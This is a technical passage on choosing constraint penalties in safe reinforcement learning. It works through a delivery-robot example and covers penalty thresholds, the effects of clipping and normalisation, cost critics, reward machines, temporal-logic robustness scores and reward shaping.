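Dividing by γᵀ makes the threshold grow exponentially with the time to failure. At γ = 0.99, every extra 69 steps roughly doubles the factor 1/γᵀ. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot receives a reward of −1 per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it receives a reward of 1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks. They discount continuously, so a reward t units of time away is multiplied by e^(−t/τ), where τ measures how far ahead the agent looks. With τ = 1, their formula gives a threshold of 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time, 39 if it lasts 3 and 295 if it lasts 5.

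Looking further ahead lowers the threshold only up to a point. For a fall of 1 unit, raising τ from 0.2 to 2 lowers the threshold from 59 to 4.3. Raising τ to 10 brings the threshold back up to 5.4, because the agent gives more weight to the cost of staying on the shelf. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one failure leads to another, it is better to penalise the first.

#### Where the theorem stops applying

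The limit on the time to failure rules out some standard models, because in a smooth mathematical model a system that has only just left the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. Massiani and colleagues point out that real machines often don't behave this way. If the run continues after a failure, as the delivery robot's does, the threshold has to be higher to offset the rewards the agent can still collect. The theorem describes controllers with exactly the best score, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for a neural network, which only approximates such a controller.

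Many actor-critic methods add a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's choice of action. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite penalty is then exact, because the best-scoring policy gives every action some probability. A large enough penalty can still make the probability of unsafe actions as small as the designer wants. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is also the optimal action in the constrained problem.

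An entropy-regularised controller chooses each sub-policy with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the sub-policy's expected return and the temperature α sets the strength of the entropy bonus. In the first version of the delivery example, with α = 1 and P = 41, just above the threshold, the controller still takes SHORT on about 49% of runs. This falls to 4.7% at P = 100 and 0.03% at P = 200. A designer who uses such a method should either set the penalty well above the threshold or have the finished controller always take its most likely choice. The algorithm from Thomas and colleagues is built on a method of this kind, so their bound isn't exact for it either.

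The weight needed also depends on the penalty's shape. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the amount by which a policy exceeds a cost limit, usually need an infinite weight to enforce the limit exactly. For example, suppose exceeding a limit by x earns the agent a reward of x and a penalty of wx², where w is the weight. The best x is then 1/(2w), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero. With a penalty of wx instead, any w above 1 would make the best x zero.

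### Random outcomes and the Minmax penalty

When a robot shares a building with people, the same action can have different outcomes. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension for random environments but didn't test it. Let p be the highest chance of a violation that a safe action may carry, and let q be the lowest chance that an unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps. Their formula divides by qγᴴ − p, so it gives a usable penalty only if qγᴴ is larger than p.

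They use a single cut-off p to separate safe actions from unsafe ones, and note that q then can't be larger than p. So the condition as written can never hold. The idea still works if there is a gap between the risks of the two kinds of action. In the second version of the delivery example, the divisor without discounting is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 and the difference in return is 2, so the threshold is 2 / 0.04 = 50.

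In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) designed their method for random outcomes from the start. Their Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that gives the best-scoring policy the lowest achievable chance of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards are. That chance may be above zero.

They bound this penalty using two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest average run length among all policies that eventually finish. The controllability K is the smallest non-zero difference that switching policies can make to the chance of ending safely. A penalty larger than the following amount is enough:

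(r_max − r_min) × D / K

This has the same form as the earlier threshold, extra return divided by extra violations. The numerator is the most any policy could gain over another in a run of average length D. The denominator is the smallest extra risk a policy could take to get it.

The delivery robot's reward per step ranges from −0.1 to 9.9, a span of 10. The top value is the reward for a delivery minus the 0.1 deducted for the last step. The longest run takes 30 steps. In the first version, the only difference in risk among the three sub-policies is 5 percentage points. The bound is therefore 10 × 30/0.05 = 6,000, but the robot needs a penalty of only 40.

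A penalty below the Minmax penalty may therefore still be safe. It fails for at least one set of task rewards in the allowed range, but it may work for the rewards that the designer has chosen. The satellite that needed only a penalty above zero is another example. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the Minmax penalty, but they prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

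#### Estimating the penalty during training

In practice, the penalty can be estimated from the agent's own value estimates. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that adds no settings to tune. The algorithm records the agent's highest and lowest state-value estimates so far. Whenever the agent makes an unsafe transition, it receives the difference between them as a penalty. The penalty changes as the estimates do, and the rest of the training stays the same.

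The method avoids calculating D and K, but it doesn't explicitly correct for how rare violations are. For the delivery robot, state values before any penalty range from about 0 to 9.9, so the first penalty would be about 10, a quarter of the penalty needed in the first version. Penalties lower some of the value estimates, so that range may then widen, but a designer should check that it passes the threshold.

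Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the *ROSARL* algorithm in a gridworld where the agent starts next to lava and must reach a goal. A slip probability sets how often a random move replaces the agent's chosen move. With no slipping, a fairly small penalty was enough for the agent to avoid the lava consistently and earn the highest return. As the slip probability rose to 0.5, the algorithm learned a larger penalty and the agent took longer, safer routes. The agent still failed more often, because it starts beside the lava and can slip into it whatever the penalty.

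Another test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal among hazards. Earlier work often allowed a cost of around 25 per run, but this comparison set the cost limit for the competing methods to zero. Those methods got high returns but still failed fairly often. The agent with the learned penalty failed much less often but got lower returns, partly because the task rewarded it for moving towards the goal and safe routes are often less direct. In both tests, reaching an unsafe state ended the run. The learned penalty treats all unsafe states as equally bad, so it can't distinguish between breaking a vase and hitting a child.

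### When a penalty is too large

In the second version of the delivery example, the average returns are:

- SHORT: 9 − 0.05P
- DETOUR: 7 − 0.01P
- WAIT: 0

DETOUR beats SHORT when P is above 50. It beats WAIT only when 0.01P is less than 7, so P must be below 700. Above 700, WAIT scores best, and it leaves every parcel undelivered.

| Penalty P | SHORT | DETOUR | WAIT | Best-scoring choice | Violations per 1,000 runs |
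|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 6.8 | 0 | SHORT | 50 |
| 100 | 4 | 6 | 0 | DETOUR | 10 |
| 500 | −16 | 2 | 0 | DETOUR | 10 |
| 1,000 | −41 | −3 | 0 | WAIT | 0 |

This is consistent with the theorem that larger penalties do no harm, because the theorem compares the trained controller with the best controller that never fails. In the first version of the example, that controller is DETOUR, which never incurs the penalty and so keeps its return of 7 whether P is 41 or 41 million. In the second version, only WAIT never fails, and a large enough penalty correctly makes it the best choice. Larger penalties leave deliveries unharmed only if the robot has a risk-free way to make them.

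Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in random environments where no controller can be certain of avoiding failure, and they suggest limiting the risk of failure instead. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) shows that, with a large enough penalty, some control inputs that satisfy the constraints are close to those the best policy produces. This result also requires that some policy can satisfy the constraints.

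Worst-case bounds can easily exceed the useful range. In the second version, the smallest difference in risk is the 1 percentage point between DETOUR and WAIT, so the Minmax bound is 10 × 30/0.01 = 30,000. With a penalty that large, the robot would never move. Staying still does minimize the chance of a violation, which is all the Minmax penalty is meant to ensure.

The useful range of penalties depends on the task rewards and on DETOUR's violation rate. Adding the speed bonus of 2 for SHORT raises the lower end from 50 to 100. If a delivery earned 4 instead of 10, the lower end would stay at 50 but the upper end would fall to 100. If DETOUR's violation rate were 3%, the range would run from 100 to about 233. Once that rate reaches about 3.9%, no penalty makes DETOUR the best choice, and the controller switches directly from SHORT to WAIT at P = 180.

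Designers seldom know violation rates precisely, so it makes sense to choose a penalty well away from both limits. In the second version, a penalty of about 190 is a factor of 3.7 from each limit. *CSPO* also warns that large penalties can make learning noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious, which is another reason to avoid the upper end. Even a penalty in the middle of the range leaves DETOUR with 10 violations per 1,000 deliveries. If the specification allows fewer, the designer needs a safer sub-policy.

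### Agents that stop acting

Doing nothing becomes the best-scoring choice at the upper limit of 700, but a learner can settle on doing nothing at much lower penalties. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports this for constrained policy optimization (CPO), a method that trains an agent to stay within a cost limit. With tighter cost limits, the agent failed less often and became more cautious. At a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and stayed still. The paper attributes this to heavy penalties early in training, which left the agent stuck in a locally optimal solution.

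Doing nothing can also score best when the task reward is missing. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty alone ended with a success rate of zero in every run. Removing the delivery robot's reward of 10 for a delivery would have the same effect, since WAIT would then score best at any penalty, including zero. *RLVP* recommends penalising only harmful actions, never a failure to act, and keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive to do the task.

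*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent could either act and risk a penalty for an error, or abstain. The best policy would still have acted in 46.9% of cases, but the trained agent never acted and lost all of the available benefit. A redesign that removed abstaining from the agent's actions recovered 97% of that benefit. WAIT gives the delivery controller the same kind of option, so a violation rate of zero could mean that the robot has stopped making deliveries. A designer should therefore record how often the controller chooses WAIT during training.

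## How does an actor-critic learner cope with very large penalties?

In the second version of the delivery example, DETOUR has the highest average return for any penalty between 50 and 700, but a learner has to estimate that average from individual runs. At P = 600, a DETOUR run returns either 7 or −593, and it takes thousands of runs to get a reliable estimate of the average, which is 1.

The reward in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts 500 when a robot car crashes and 100 for a lesser collision, and adds small bonuses for moving and for heading towards the exit. The designers chose these values so that safety would clearly dominate. An actor-critic learner can usually cope with penalties this large, but several standard techniques for doing so weaken or erase them.

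### What one violation does to the updates

For a sub-policy o that runs from state s to state s′ in k steps, the critic's target is

y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

If the whole run ends at s′, the last term is zero. The critic changes its estimate V(s) to reduce the squared error (y − V(s))². The actor changes its parameters θ by

Δθ = αδ∇log π(o|s), where δ = y − V(s)

Here π(o|s) is the probability of choosing o, α is the step size, and ∇log π(o|s) is the direction of change that makes o more likely. Both updates are proportional to δ, so a large penalty produces a large update.

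Suppose a controller always chooses DETOUR at P = 600, and its critic has correctly learned the average of 1. A clean run gives δ = 6 and a run with a violation gives δ = −594. If exactly one of 100 runs has a violation, the 99 small pushes towards DETOUR cancel the one large push away from it. But about 37% of batches of 100 runs contain no violation, and about 26% contain two or more.

The standard deviation of DETOUR's return is P × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1P, which is about 60 here. Suppose the designer adds another detour that is equally risky but five steps shorter, so it returns 0.5 more on average. The standard error of an average over n runs is 60/√n, which falls to 0.5 only after about 14,000 runs. If both averages are unknown, the comparison takes twice as many runs of each route. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the penalty, so at P = 100 the 14,000 would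 fall to about 400.

Telling SHORT from DETOUR is much easier. Their averages differ by 22 at P = 600, and that difference equals one standard error after about 43 runs of each. The learner can therefore still tell risky choices from safer ones, but the penalty obscures the small rewards. DETOUR and WAIT are harder to tell apart because DETOUR is better by only 1, a difference that takes about 3,600 runs to equal one standard error.

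Few learners would try DETOUR that many times. Suppose the three sub-policies start equally likely, the critic's estimate is zero and α is 0.01. In a simple actor with one adjustable score per sub-policy, one violation cuts the probability of DETOUR from 33% to about 0.13%. The controller then tries DETOUR only about once in 750 runs, so it rarely gets the clean runs that would correct this low probability. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, reduces this risk by limiting how much each update can gain from changing a choice's probability.

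A penalty can be too large for exploration even when it is smaller than the task reward, and using PPO doesn't remove this risk. Ascari and colleagues trained a controller with PPO on a large map where reaching the goal earned 1. The controller solved the task without a penalty, but its return was zero with each of the six penalties they tried, from 0.1 to 1.

### Clipping and normalisation can erase the penalty

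Squared error gives rare violations disproportionate weight. If one run in a batch of 100 DETOUR runs has a violation, that run accounts for 99% of the total squared error. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so correcting this error can disturb its estimates for states far from any occupied aisle.

One common fix is to cap the size of the critic's errors at 1. The critic's estimate then settles where the upward and downward updates balance, which is at 6.99 for DETOUR and 8.95 for SHORT. Raising the penalty doesn't change either estimate, so SHORT looks better at P = 600 and would still look better at P = 6 million.

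Another fix is to clip the rewards themselves, often to the range from −1 to 1. For the delivery robot, this reduces the size of both the delivery reward and the large penalty to 1, but leaves the 0.1 deducted for each step unchanged. SHORT then averages about 0.06, DETOUR about −1.91 and WAIT 0, so the controller learns to take SHORT. Clipping the total for each sub-policy instead would put DETOUR (0.98) ahead of SHORT (0.90), but every clean delivery would earn 1 however long it took.

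Reward clipping became popular through Atari games, where it often works well. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that many of those games happen to be designed so that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, is a good strategy. But a controller with a hard constraint has to learn from the size of the penalty, which clipping removes.

Normalisation can have a similar effect. Standard PPO programs subtract the batch average from the actor's learning signal and divide by its spread (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*). If each batch has four SHORT runs and four DETOUR runs, about 78% of batches contain no violation, and in those each SHORT run scores +1 and each DETOUR run −1. When one SHORT run commits a violation, the four SHORT runs average only −0.38, however large the penalty. The controller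 therefore drifts towards SHORT. Dong and colleagues found the same effect in language models.

Larger batches help. With 100 runs in a batch, again half of each kind, fewer than 5% of batches contain no violations, and the penalty pushes the controller towards DETOUR. A designer can also divide by a running average of the spread over many batches, so that a batch without violations doesn't magnify small differences in speed.

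### Ending the run at a violation

Many training programs end the run when the robot crashes. The critic's target then includes the penalty but no later rewards, so the critic learns the return only up to the first collision, as *ReBound* (2026) shows for standard Q-learning. The effect on behaviour depends on the sign of the rewards the robot would otherwise have collected.

Ending a run when the learner fails deters failure, because the learner loses the positive rewards it could have earned afterward. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to perform physical skills, used this to discourage falls. Ending the run at a fall also kept the early training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

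If the rewards are negative, an agent can get a higher return by crashing early, as the planning method that headed for the crash state did. A robot that hasn't yet learned to deliver and has 200 steps left, each with a penalty of 0.1, gets a return of −20 if it carries on but −10 if it crashes with a penalty of 10. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), ending runs early created a false optimum in which a pendulum that should balance upright went straight to a state that ended the run. Designers often add a bonus for every step the agent survives, but the bonus has to outweigh the penalties for that step.

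The problem still appears in current work such as *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which trained a robot arm to reach a target among pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, a policy without the extra safety reward collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The arm lost reward at every step for time and for its distance from the target, so ending the episode early may well have increased its total reward. In the main experiments, the arm could pass through the pillars but lost 0.2 reward for each step inside one.

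A designer can also treat a violation as the end of the run only when training the critic. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) marks a collision as final in the training data but lets the robot keep driving. Later rewards can't offset the penalty, and the robot still gathers experience near obstacles. The method discards the first collision-free step after each crash because that step could give the critic a conflicting signal. For the delivery robot, cutting off the target at a violation would also remove the delivery reward of 10, which would lower the penalty needed in the first version from 40 to 30. If the violation happens on step 6 of a 10-step sub-policy, the controller's target should include only the first six rewards.

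*CaT* (2024) makes the cut-off gradual for legged robots. The larger a violation, the more likely it is to end future reward, so a robot that slightly exceeds a limit can still learn to recover. Future rewards must be positive, because cutting off negative ones would reward failure.

### Separate critics for reward and cost

A more direct remedy is to leave the penalty out of the reward critic. A second critic then learns the expected cost, with a target of the same form:

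y_C = c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹cₖ + γᵏV_C(s′)

The cost signal c is 1 at a violation and 0 otherwise. For DETOUR, the reward critic learns a value of 7 from runs that all return 7, and the cost critic learns a value of 0.01 from runs with a total cost of 0 or 1. The cost critic's errors never exceed 1, however large the penalty. The actor applies the penalty P only when it combines the critics' errors as δ − Pδ_C, where δ is the reward critic's error and δ_C is the cost critic's.

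This makes the critics easier to train, but it adds no information about rare events. If the actor multiplies a noisy cost signal by 600, the combined signal is as noisy as before. Telling the two equally risky detours apart still takes about 14,000 runs, unless the cost critic can learn that their risk is the same, for example because both cross the same aisle. The noise also matters less if the controller only has to keep the cost below a limit, since it can then choose between acceptable routes by reward alone.

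Recent work supports this mixed view. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one policy from separate reward and cost critics, with a smooth penalty that takes effect gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) uses a separate critic for penalties on unsafe actions, but the penalty's scale still strongly affected how stably that critic learned. A quadrotor needed larger penalties, while a low penalty worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal. Because the penalty was part of the critic's target, its scale could disturb learning in a way that a count of violations would not.

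#### One critic for each reward

The same idea extends to every part of the reward. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, gave each object in the game Ms. Pac-Man its own value estimate, called a head, and added the heads together to choose a move. Eating a pellet earned 10 points and touching a ghost lost 1,000.

The agent improved to about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets were left, the ghost values outweighed the pellet values and the agent struggled to finish the level. This problem grew as the agent learned to predict ghosts better. The researchers rescaled the combined pellet and other point-scoring values to between 0 and 1 and reduced the ghost weight to 10. The final agent, which also had better exploration, scored 25,304 against a human score of 15,693. Separate heads let the researchers see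 that the penalty was outweighing small rewards and correct the balance, though they didn't prevent the problem.

The original method calculates each head's value as if future actions will suit that head alone, which is a flaw when there are constraints. Suppose the delivery robot first decides whether to pick up a parcel. The delivery head's value for picking it up is 9, based on taking SHORT next, while the violation head's value is 0, based on taking WAIT. The total is 9, but at P = 100 the robot can achieve at most 6. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes a later method that avoids this by using the same next action for every head, the one with the highest total.

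In a more recent test on simulated robots, Munn and colleagues gave PPO a separate head for each reward term but divided all the learning signals by one common number, so that the terms kept their relative sizes. Separate heads alone improved results by 2.1% on 13 standard tasks but lowered them by 12% on two groups of harder tasks with extra objectives. They then added priorities, so that when two terms' updates to the actor conflicted, the method removed the conflicting part of the lower-priority update. With priorities, results improved by 4.6% on the standard tasks and 41.2% on the harder ones.

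Munn and colleagues gave task rewards priority over penalties for things like energy use. That order suits preferences, but a hard constraint would need the violation penalty to take priority over the task reward. They did not test this order in their experiments.

*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them. In language-model training, this preserved distinctions that joint normalisation lost and prevented a training collapse on a mathematics task. But separate normalisation also removes the difference between a constraint penalty of 50 and one of 600, so the designer would have to apply the penalty's weight afterwards.

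### Rescaling the critic's values

PopArt, introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), tracks the mean and spread of the critic's targets and trains the critic on normalised values. It was designed to replace reward clipping. Across Atari games, the typical size of an update varied by a factor of less than 100 with PopArt, almost 10,000 with clipping and more than a million with neither. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), agents without PopArt or clipping learned nothing on at least half of the games.

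Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested PopArt on Catch, a simple game, with every reward multiplied by 1,000. On a scale where 1 is perfect play, a standard actor-critic scored 0.002 and the same learner with PopArt scored 0.996. This is strong evidence that PopArt handles large numbers, but a hard constraint creates a large ratio between rewards, which PopArt leaves unchanged. Dividing the delivery robot's returns by 60 makes the penalty manageable but also shrinks the 0.5 difference between the two detours to 0.008.

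Other methods compress large values more than small ones. Symlog, for example, replaces x with ln(1 + x) if x is positive and with −ln(1 − x) if it is negative. A return of 7 becomes 2.08 and a return of −593 becomes −6.39. The penalty no longer dominates the critic's errors, but if the critic averages the compressed values and then reverses the compression, it gives rare violations too little weight. It estimates DETOUR at about 6.4 when the true average is 1.

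A critic can avoid this by predicting a probability for each possible return and then averaging the returns themselves. Luo shows that such a critic also handles large values well, because the update for each possible outcome is proportional to the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, which never exceeds 1. A violation still produces a larger update than a run without one, but raising the penalty from 60 to 600 doesn't increase the update further.

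### Predicting the whole distribution of cost

Predicted probabilities also let a designer train a controller to improve its worst runs instead of its average. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a chosen share of runs with the worst results. In the second version, DETOUR averages 0.01 violations per run overall, but one per run in the worst 1%.

Some methods, including the version of WCSAC that *BCPPO* (2026) uses as a comparison, model cost with a bell curve, which can underestimate the worst outcomes. A bell curve with DETOUR's mean and spread puts the average of the worst 1% at about 0.28 violations, when the true value is 1. For a violation that either happens or doesn't, predicting its probability directly is simpler and more accurate.

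*BCPPO* adds a penalty to actions whose predicted cost depends heavily on how the critic was trained. The researchers copied five trained models and gave each copy one update with the penalty and one without. In all five, the penalty made actions with more uncertain costs less likely, though the correlation was weak (about −0.12). The paper notes that this shows only the direction of a single update and doesn't establish that the finished policy has fewer very costly runs.

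### Raising the penalty gradually

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the agent's driving improves. *SoloParkour* (2024) trained a legged robot to cross obstacles and enforced the soft constraints more strongly as training went on, which gave the robot time to discover agile movements. It enforced the hard constraints at full strength from the start.

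That distinction matters because a penalty that starts too low can teach the controller the wrong choice. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty rises steadily from 0 to 190 over 10,000 training runs in the second version. SHORT scores best until the penalty reaches 50. A controller that follows the best-scoring choice would take SHORT for about 2,600 runs and commit about 130 violations, compared with 26 if it had taken DETOUR. It may also learn to favor SHORT so strongly that it rarely tries DETOUR later. Starting at 60 would avoid this and still keep the early penalties small. If a starting penalty of 60 still stops the robot from exploring, the designer can start lower in simulation, where violations hurt nobody.

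Raising a penalty far beyond what is needed to enforce a constraint brings little benefit. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) trained agents to explore as widely as possible within a constraint, and found that increasing the penalty past that point mainly slowed training and left the final results almost unchanged.

### Learning the sub-policies as well

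So far the sub-policies have been fixed. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to learn them together with the controller, including when each one should end. Instead of waiting for a sub-policy to finish, the critic updates after every step, with the target

r + γ[(1 − β)Q(s′, o) + β max Q(s′, o′)]

Here β is the probability that sub-policy o terminates in s′, and the maximum is over the sub-policies o′ that the controller could choose next. If continuing is worth 1, the best alternative is worth 6 and β is 0.2, the value of arriving in s′ is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. Because continuing is worth less than switching, the learner raises β for that state. If continuing were worth more than the controller's average choice, the learner would lower β.

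This could help with large penalties. If the state shows that someone has walked into the aisle ahead, the critic can learn a low value for continuing, and the sub-policy can learn to end before the violation. The critic then attributes the penalty to the few states where the danger is visible, so the penalty adds less noise to the original choice of DETOUR.

In a four-room grid where the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, Option-Critic recovered faster than an actor-critic without sub-policies. Option-Critic also learned to play four Atari games, but its sub-policies tended to get shorter, because single actions are enough to reach the best possible return. Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 in favour of continuing a sub-policy, and an entropy bonus to stop sub-policies from becoming deterministic too soon. With a penalty of 600, errors in the critic could easily exceed the 0.01 margin.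 *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) adapts the method to neural networks that send each input to a few specialised parts.

Option-Critic has no separate treatment of constraints. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, added a term that discourages unpredictable outcomes. The learner maximises

Q(s₀, o₀) − ψE[δ²]

where s₀ and o₀ are the first state and sub-policy of the run, and ψ sets the weight of the new term. In the four-room grid, the researchers added slippery cells with random rewards between −15 and 15. These cells were no worse than others on average, but the agent learned to avoid them when ψ was 0.05.

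On Ms. Pac-Man, a weight of ψ = 0.10 raised the average score from 2,285 to 2,711. On Q\*bert, ψ = 0.25 was too large, and the score fell from 16,881 to 298. Jain and colleagues suggest starting ψ at zero and raising it gradually, but leave this for later work.

For the delivery robot, the new term would depend strongly on the penalty, because δ² grows with P². If the critic is accurate, E[δ²] is the variance of the return. With ψ = 0.05, the range of penalties that make DETOUR the best choice in the second version would shrink from 50–700 to about 24–109. A designer who added the term without lowering the penalty could end up with a robot that never delivers.

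Low variance also doesn't guarantee safety. A sub-policy that entered an occupied aisle on every run would have perfectly predictable returns, so only the ordinary penalty would discourage it, not the new term. Safe Option-Critic can make a controller more cautious about uncertain outcomes, but it doesn't limit how often the controller breaks a hard constraint.

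## How can written requirements become rewards that guide learning?

The penalties described so far work only if the training program can detect violations. A specification usually starts as a sentence, such as "never enter an occupied aisle, and deliver within 60 steps", which a program can't score directly. A designer has to turn the sentence into a formula, and the formula into rewards that arrive often enough to learn from. The designer must also decide which requirement takes priority when the robot can't satisfy both.

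### From a sentence to a formula

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time. G, for "always", requires a condition to hold at every step. F, for "eventually", requires it to hold at least once and can carry a deadline. The delivery sentence becomes

G ¬(enter ∧ person) ∧ F[0,60] delivered

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Here "enter" is true on a step when the robot crosses into an aisle, "person" is true when someone is in that aisle, and "delivered" is true once the parcel arrives.

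The formula must specify whether the robot may be in an aisle when someone else walks in, which the sentence leaves unclear. The formula above allows this because the robot isn't entering at that moment. Replacing "enter" with "inside" would forbid it, but then no route through the aisles could be certain to comply. The formula also relies on a program that uses sensor data to determine when each term is true. If the sensors miss a person in an aisle, the program records no violation when the robot enters.

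### Tracking progress with a reward machine

The formula is true or false of a whole run, but a learner needs to know its progress at each step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) proposes a finite-state machine that defines the reward and lets the learner use the reward's structure. The machine moves between states when certain events occur, and each move carries a reward.

For the delivery sentence, the machine starts in the state "carrying". It moves to "delivered" when the parcel arrives, to "violated" when the robot enters an occupied aisle, and to "late" if 60 steps pass first. Counting the steps requires 60 versions of "carrying", one for each number of steps left. The learner receives the machine's state along with its usual observations because otherwise it couldn't distinguish a robot with 50 steps left from one in the same place with 5 left, and the Markov assumption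 would fail.

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple reward of 1 for reaching the goal state and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of satisfying the whole formula. In the second version of the delivery example, SHORT scores 0.95, DETOUR 0.99 and WAIT 0, so DETOUR is the best choice without the designer having to pick a penalty. Discounting can change which choice is best. At γ = 0.99, SHORT scores about 0.87 and DETOUR about 0.74, because DETOUR's reward arrives 20 steps later.

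Under this reward, a late parcel also scores no better than a violation. If congestion made DETOUR miss the deadline on 8% of runs, its undiscounted score in the first version would fall to 0.92, and the controller would switch to SHORT. The designer can distinguish the two failures by adding a penalty P to the move into "violated", but P must pass the same threshold test as any other penalty.

#### Machines for controllers

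A reward machine can also narrow the controller's choices. In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues let the controller choose only sub-policies that move the machine towards its goal. In two grid worlds with pretrained sub-policies, this controller reached good policies on new tasks after very few training steps. To reach comparable results, controllers that could choose any sub-policy needed up to ten times as many steps as a simple baseline that followed one fixed plan.

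For the delivery robot, the same rule would remove WAIT, because waiting never moves the robot towards "delivered". But in the second version, WAIT is the only choice that never causes a violation, so a designer who narrows the choices this way should keep the safe fallback.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let one reward machine call another, and the learner trains a sub-policy for each call. In their test world, the machine for making a book calls one machine for paper and another for leather. An equivalent single machine may need exponentially more states. Agents also learned faster with a handwritten hierarchy than with the equivalent single machine.

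In their design, the whole task fails if any machine in the hierarchy enters a failure state. This is useful for hard constraints because a violation inside a sub-policy still counts after control returns to the controller. They also show how to learn the machines from recorded runs. That would be risky for a hard constraint, because the learned machine may have no failure state for a kind of violation that is missing from those runs.

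### Robustness scores

Signal temporal logic adds a number, the robustness score, that measures how far a run is from breaking a formula, or how badly it breaks it. A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula and a negative score means that it doesn't. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, set out the standard rules:

- A condition of the form f > 0 scores f.
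- "Not" reverses the sign of a score.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

Let d be the robot's distance in metres from the nearest occupied aisle, negative when the robot is inside one. Suppose d is 3 on nine steps of a 10-step run and −1 on the other. The formula "always d > 0" scores the run by its minimum, −1, but the average of d is 2.6, which looks safe. Another 20 steps at 3 metres would raise the average to about 2.9 and leave the minimum at −1. Good behaviour elsewhere in the run can therefore mask a violation if the reward uses the average, but not if it uses the minimum.

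Taking the minimum prevents high scores from offsetting a violation within a run, but reinforcement learning still averages scores across runs. If SHORT scores 3 on the 95% of runs that are clean and −1 on the other 5%, it averages 2.8. If DETOUR always passes 2 metres from an occupied aisle, it scores 2, so the learner prefers SHORT. Capping positive scores at zero would make the learner prefer DETOUR in this example, since SHORT would average −0.05 and DETOUR 0.

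Combining requirements with "and" can hide a violation too. If the delivery half of the formula scores 0.5 minus the distance to the destination in metres, a robot that stops 20 metres short scores −19.5 on that half. The combined score is the lower of the two halves' scores, so it stays at −19.5 whether or not the robot entered an occupied aisle. A designer should therefore record a separate score for each requirement.

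A score for the whole run also comes only at the end, so it does not show which steps earned it. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh instead score short windows of the run. They tested this on the cart-pole task, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The usual reward gives 1 for every step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre. An agent can collect this reward while the cart drifts slowly towards the edge, as long as the episode ends before the cart reaches it.

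Their formula required the pole to stay within 2 degrees, the cart to stay within 0.5 units, and the cart's speed to keep returning to nearly zero. They scored windows of 15 steps and used a version of the logic that multiplies scores between 0 and 1 instead of taking the minimum. Early in training, the agent trained with this reward balanced the pole longer than one trained with the usual reward. The same approach did much worse in a later comparison on harder tasks.

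### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

If the only reward comes at delivery, an untrained robot may never earn it by chance, so designers add shaping, which is extra reward for progress. Shaping can change which behaviour scores best unless it takes a particular form.

Suppose a designer adds a shaping reward of 0.5 for every step that brings the delivery robot closer to its destination and nothing for a step away. The best-scoring policy is then to circle and never deliver. In a loop of four grid cells, the robot moves away for two steps and closer for two, so it earns 1 in shaping and loses 0.4 in travel, a net gain of 0.6. In 200 steps it completes 50 loops and earns 30. A clean run on SHORT earns only 14, which is 9 before shaping plus 5 for its ten steps towards the destination.

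Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward to each step from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Over three steps, the discounted total is

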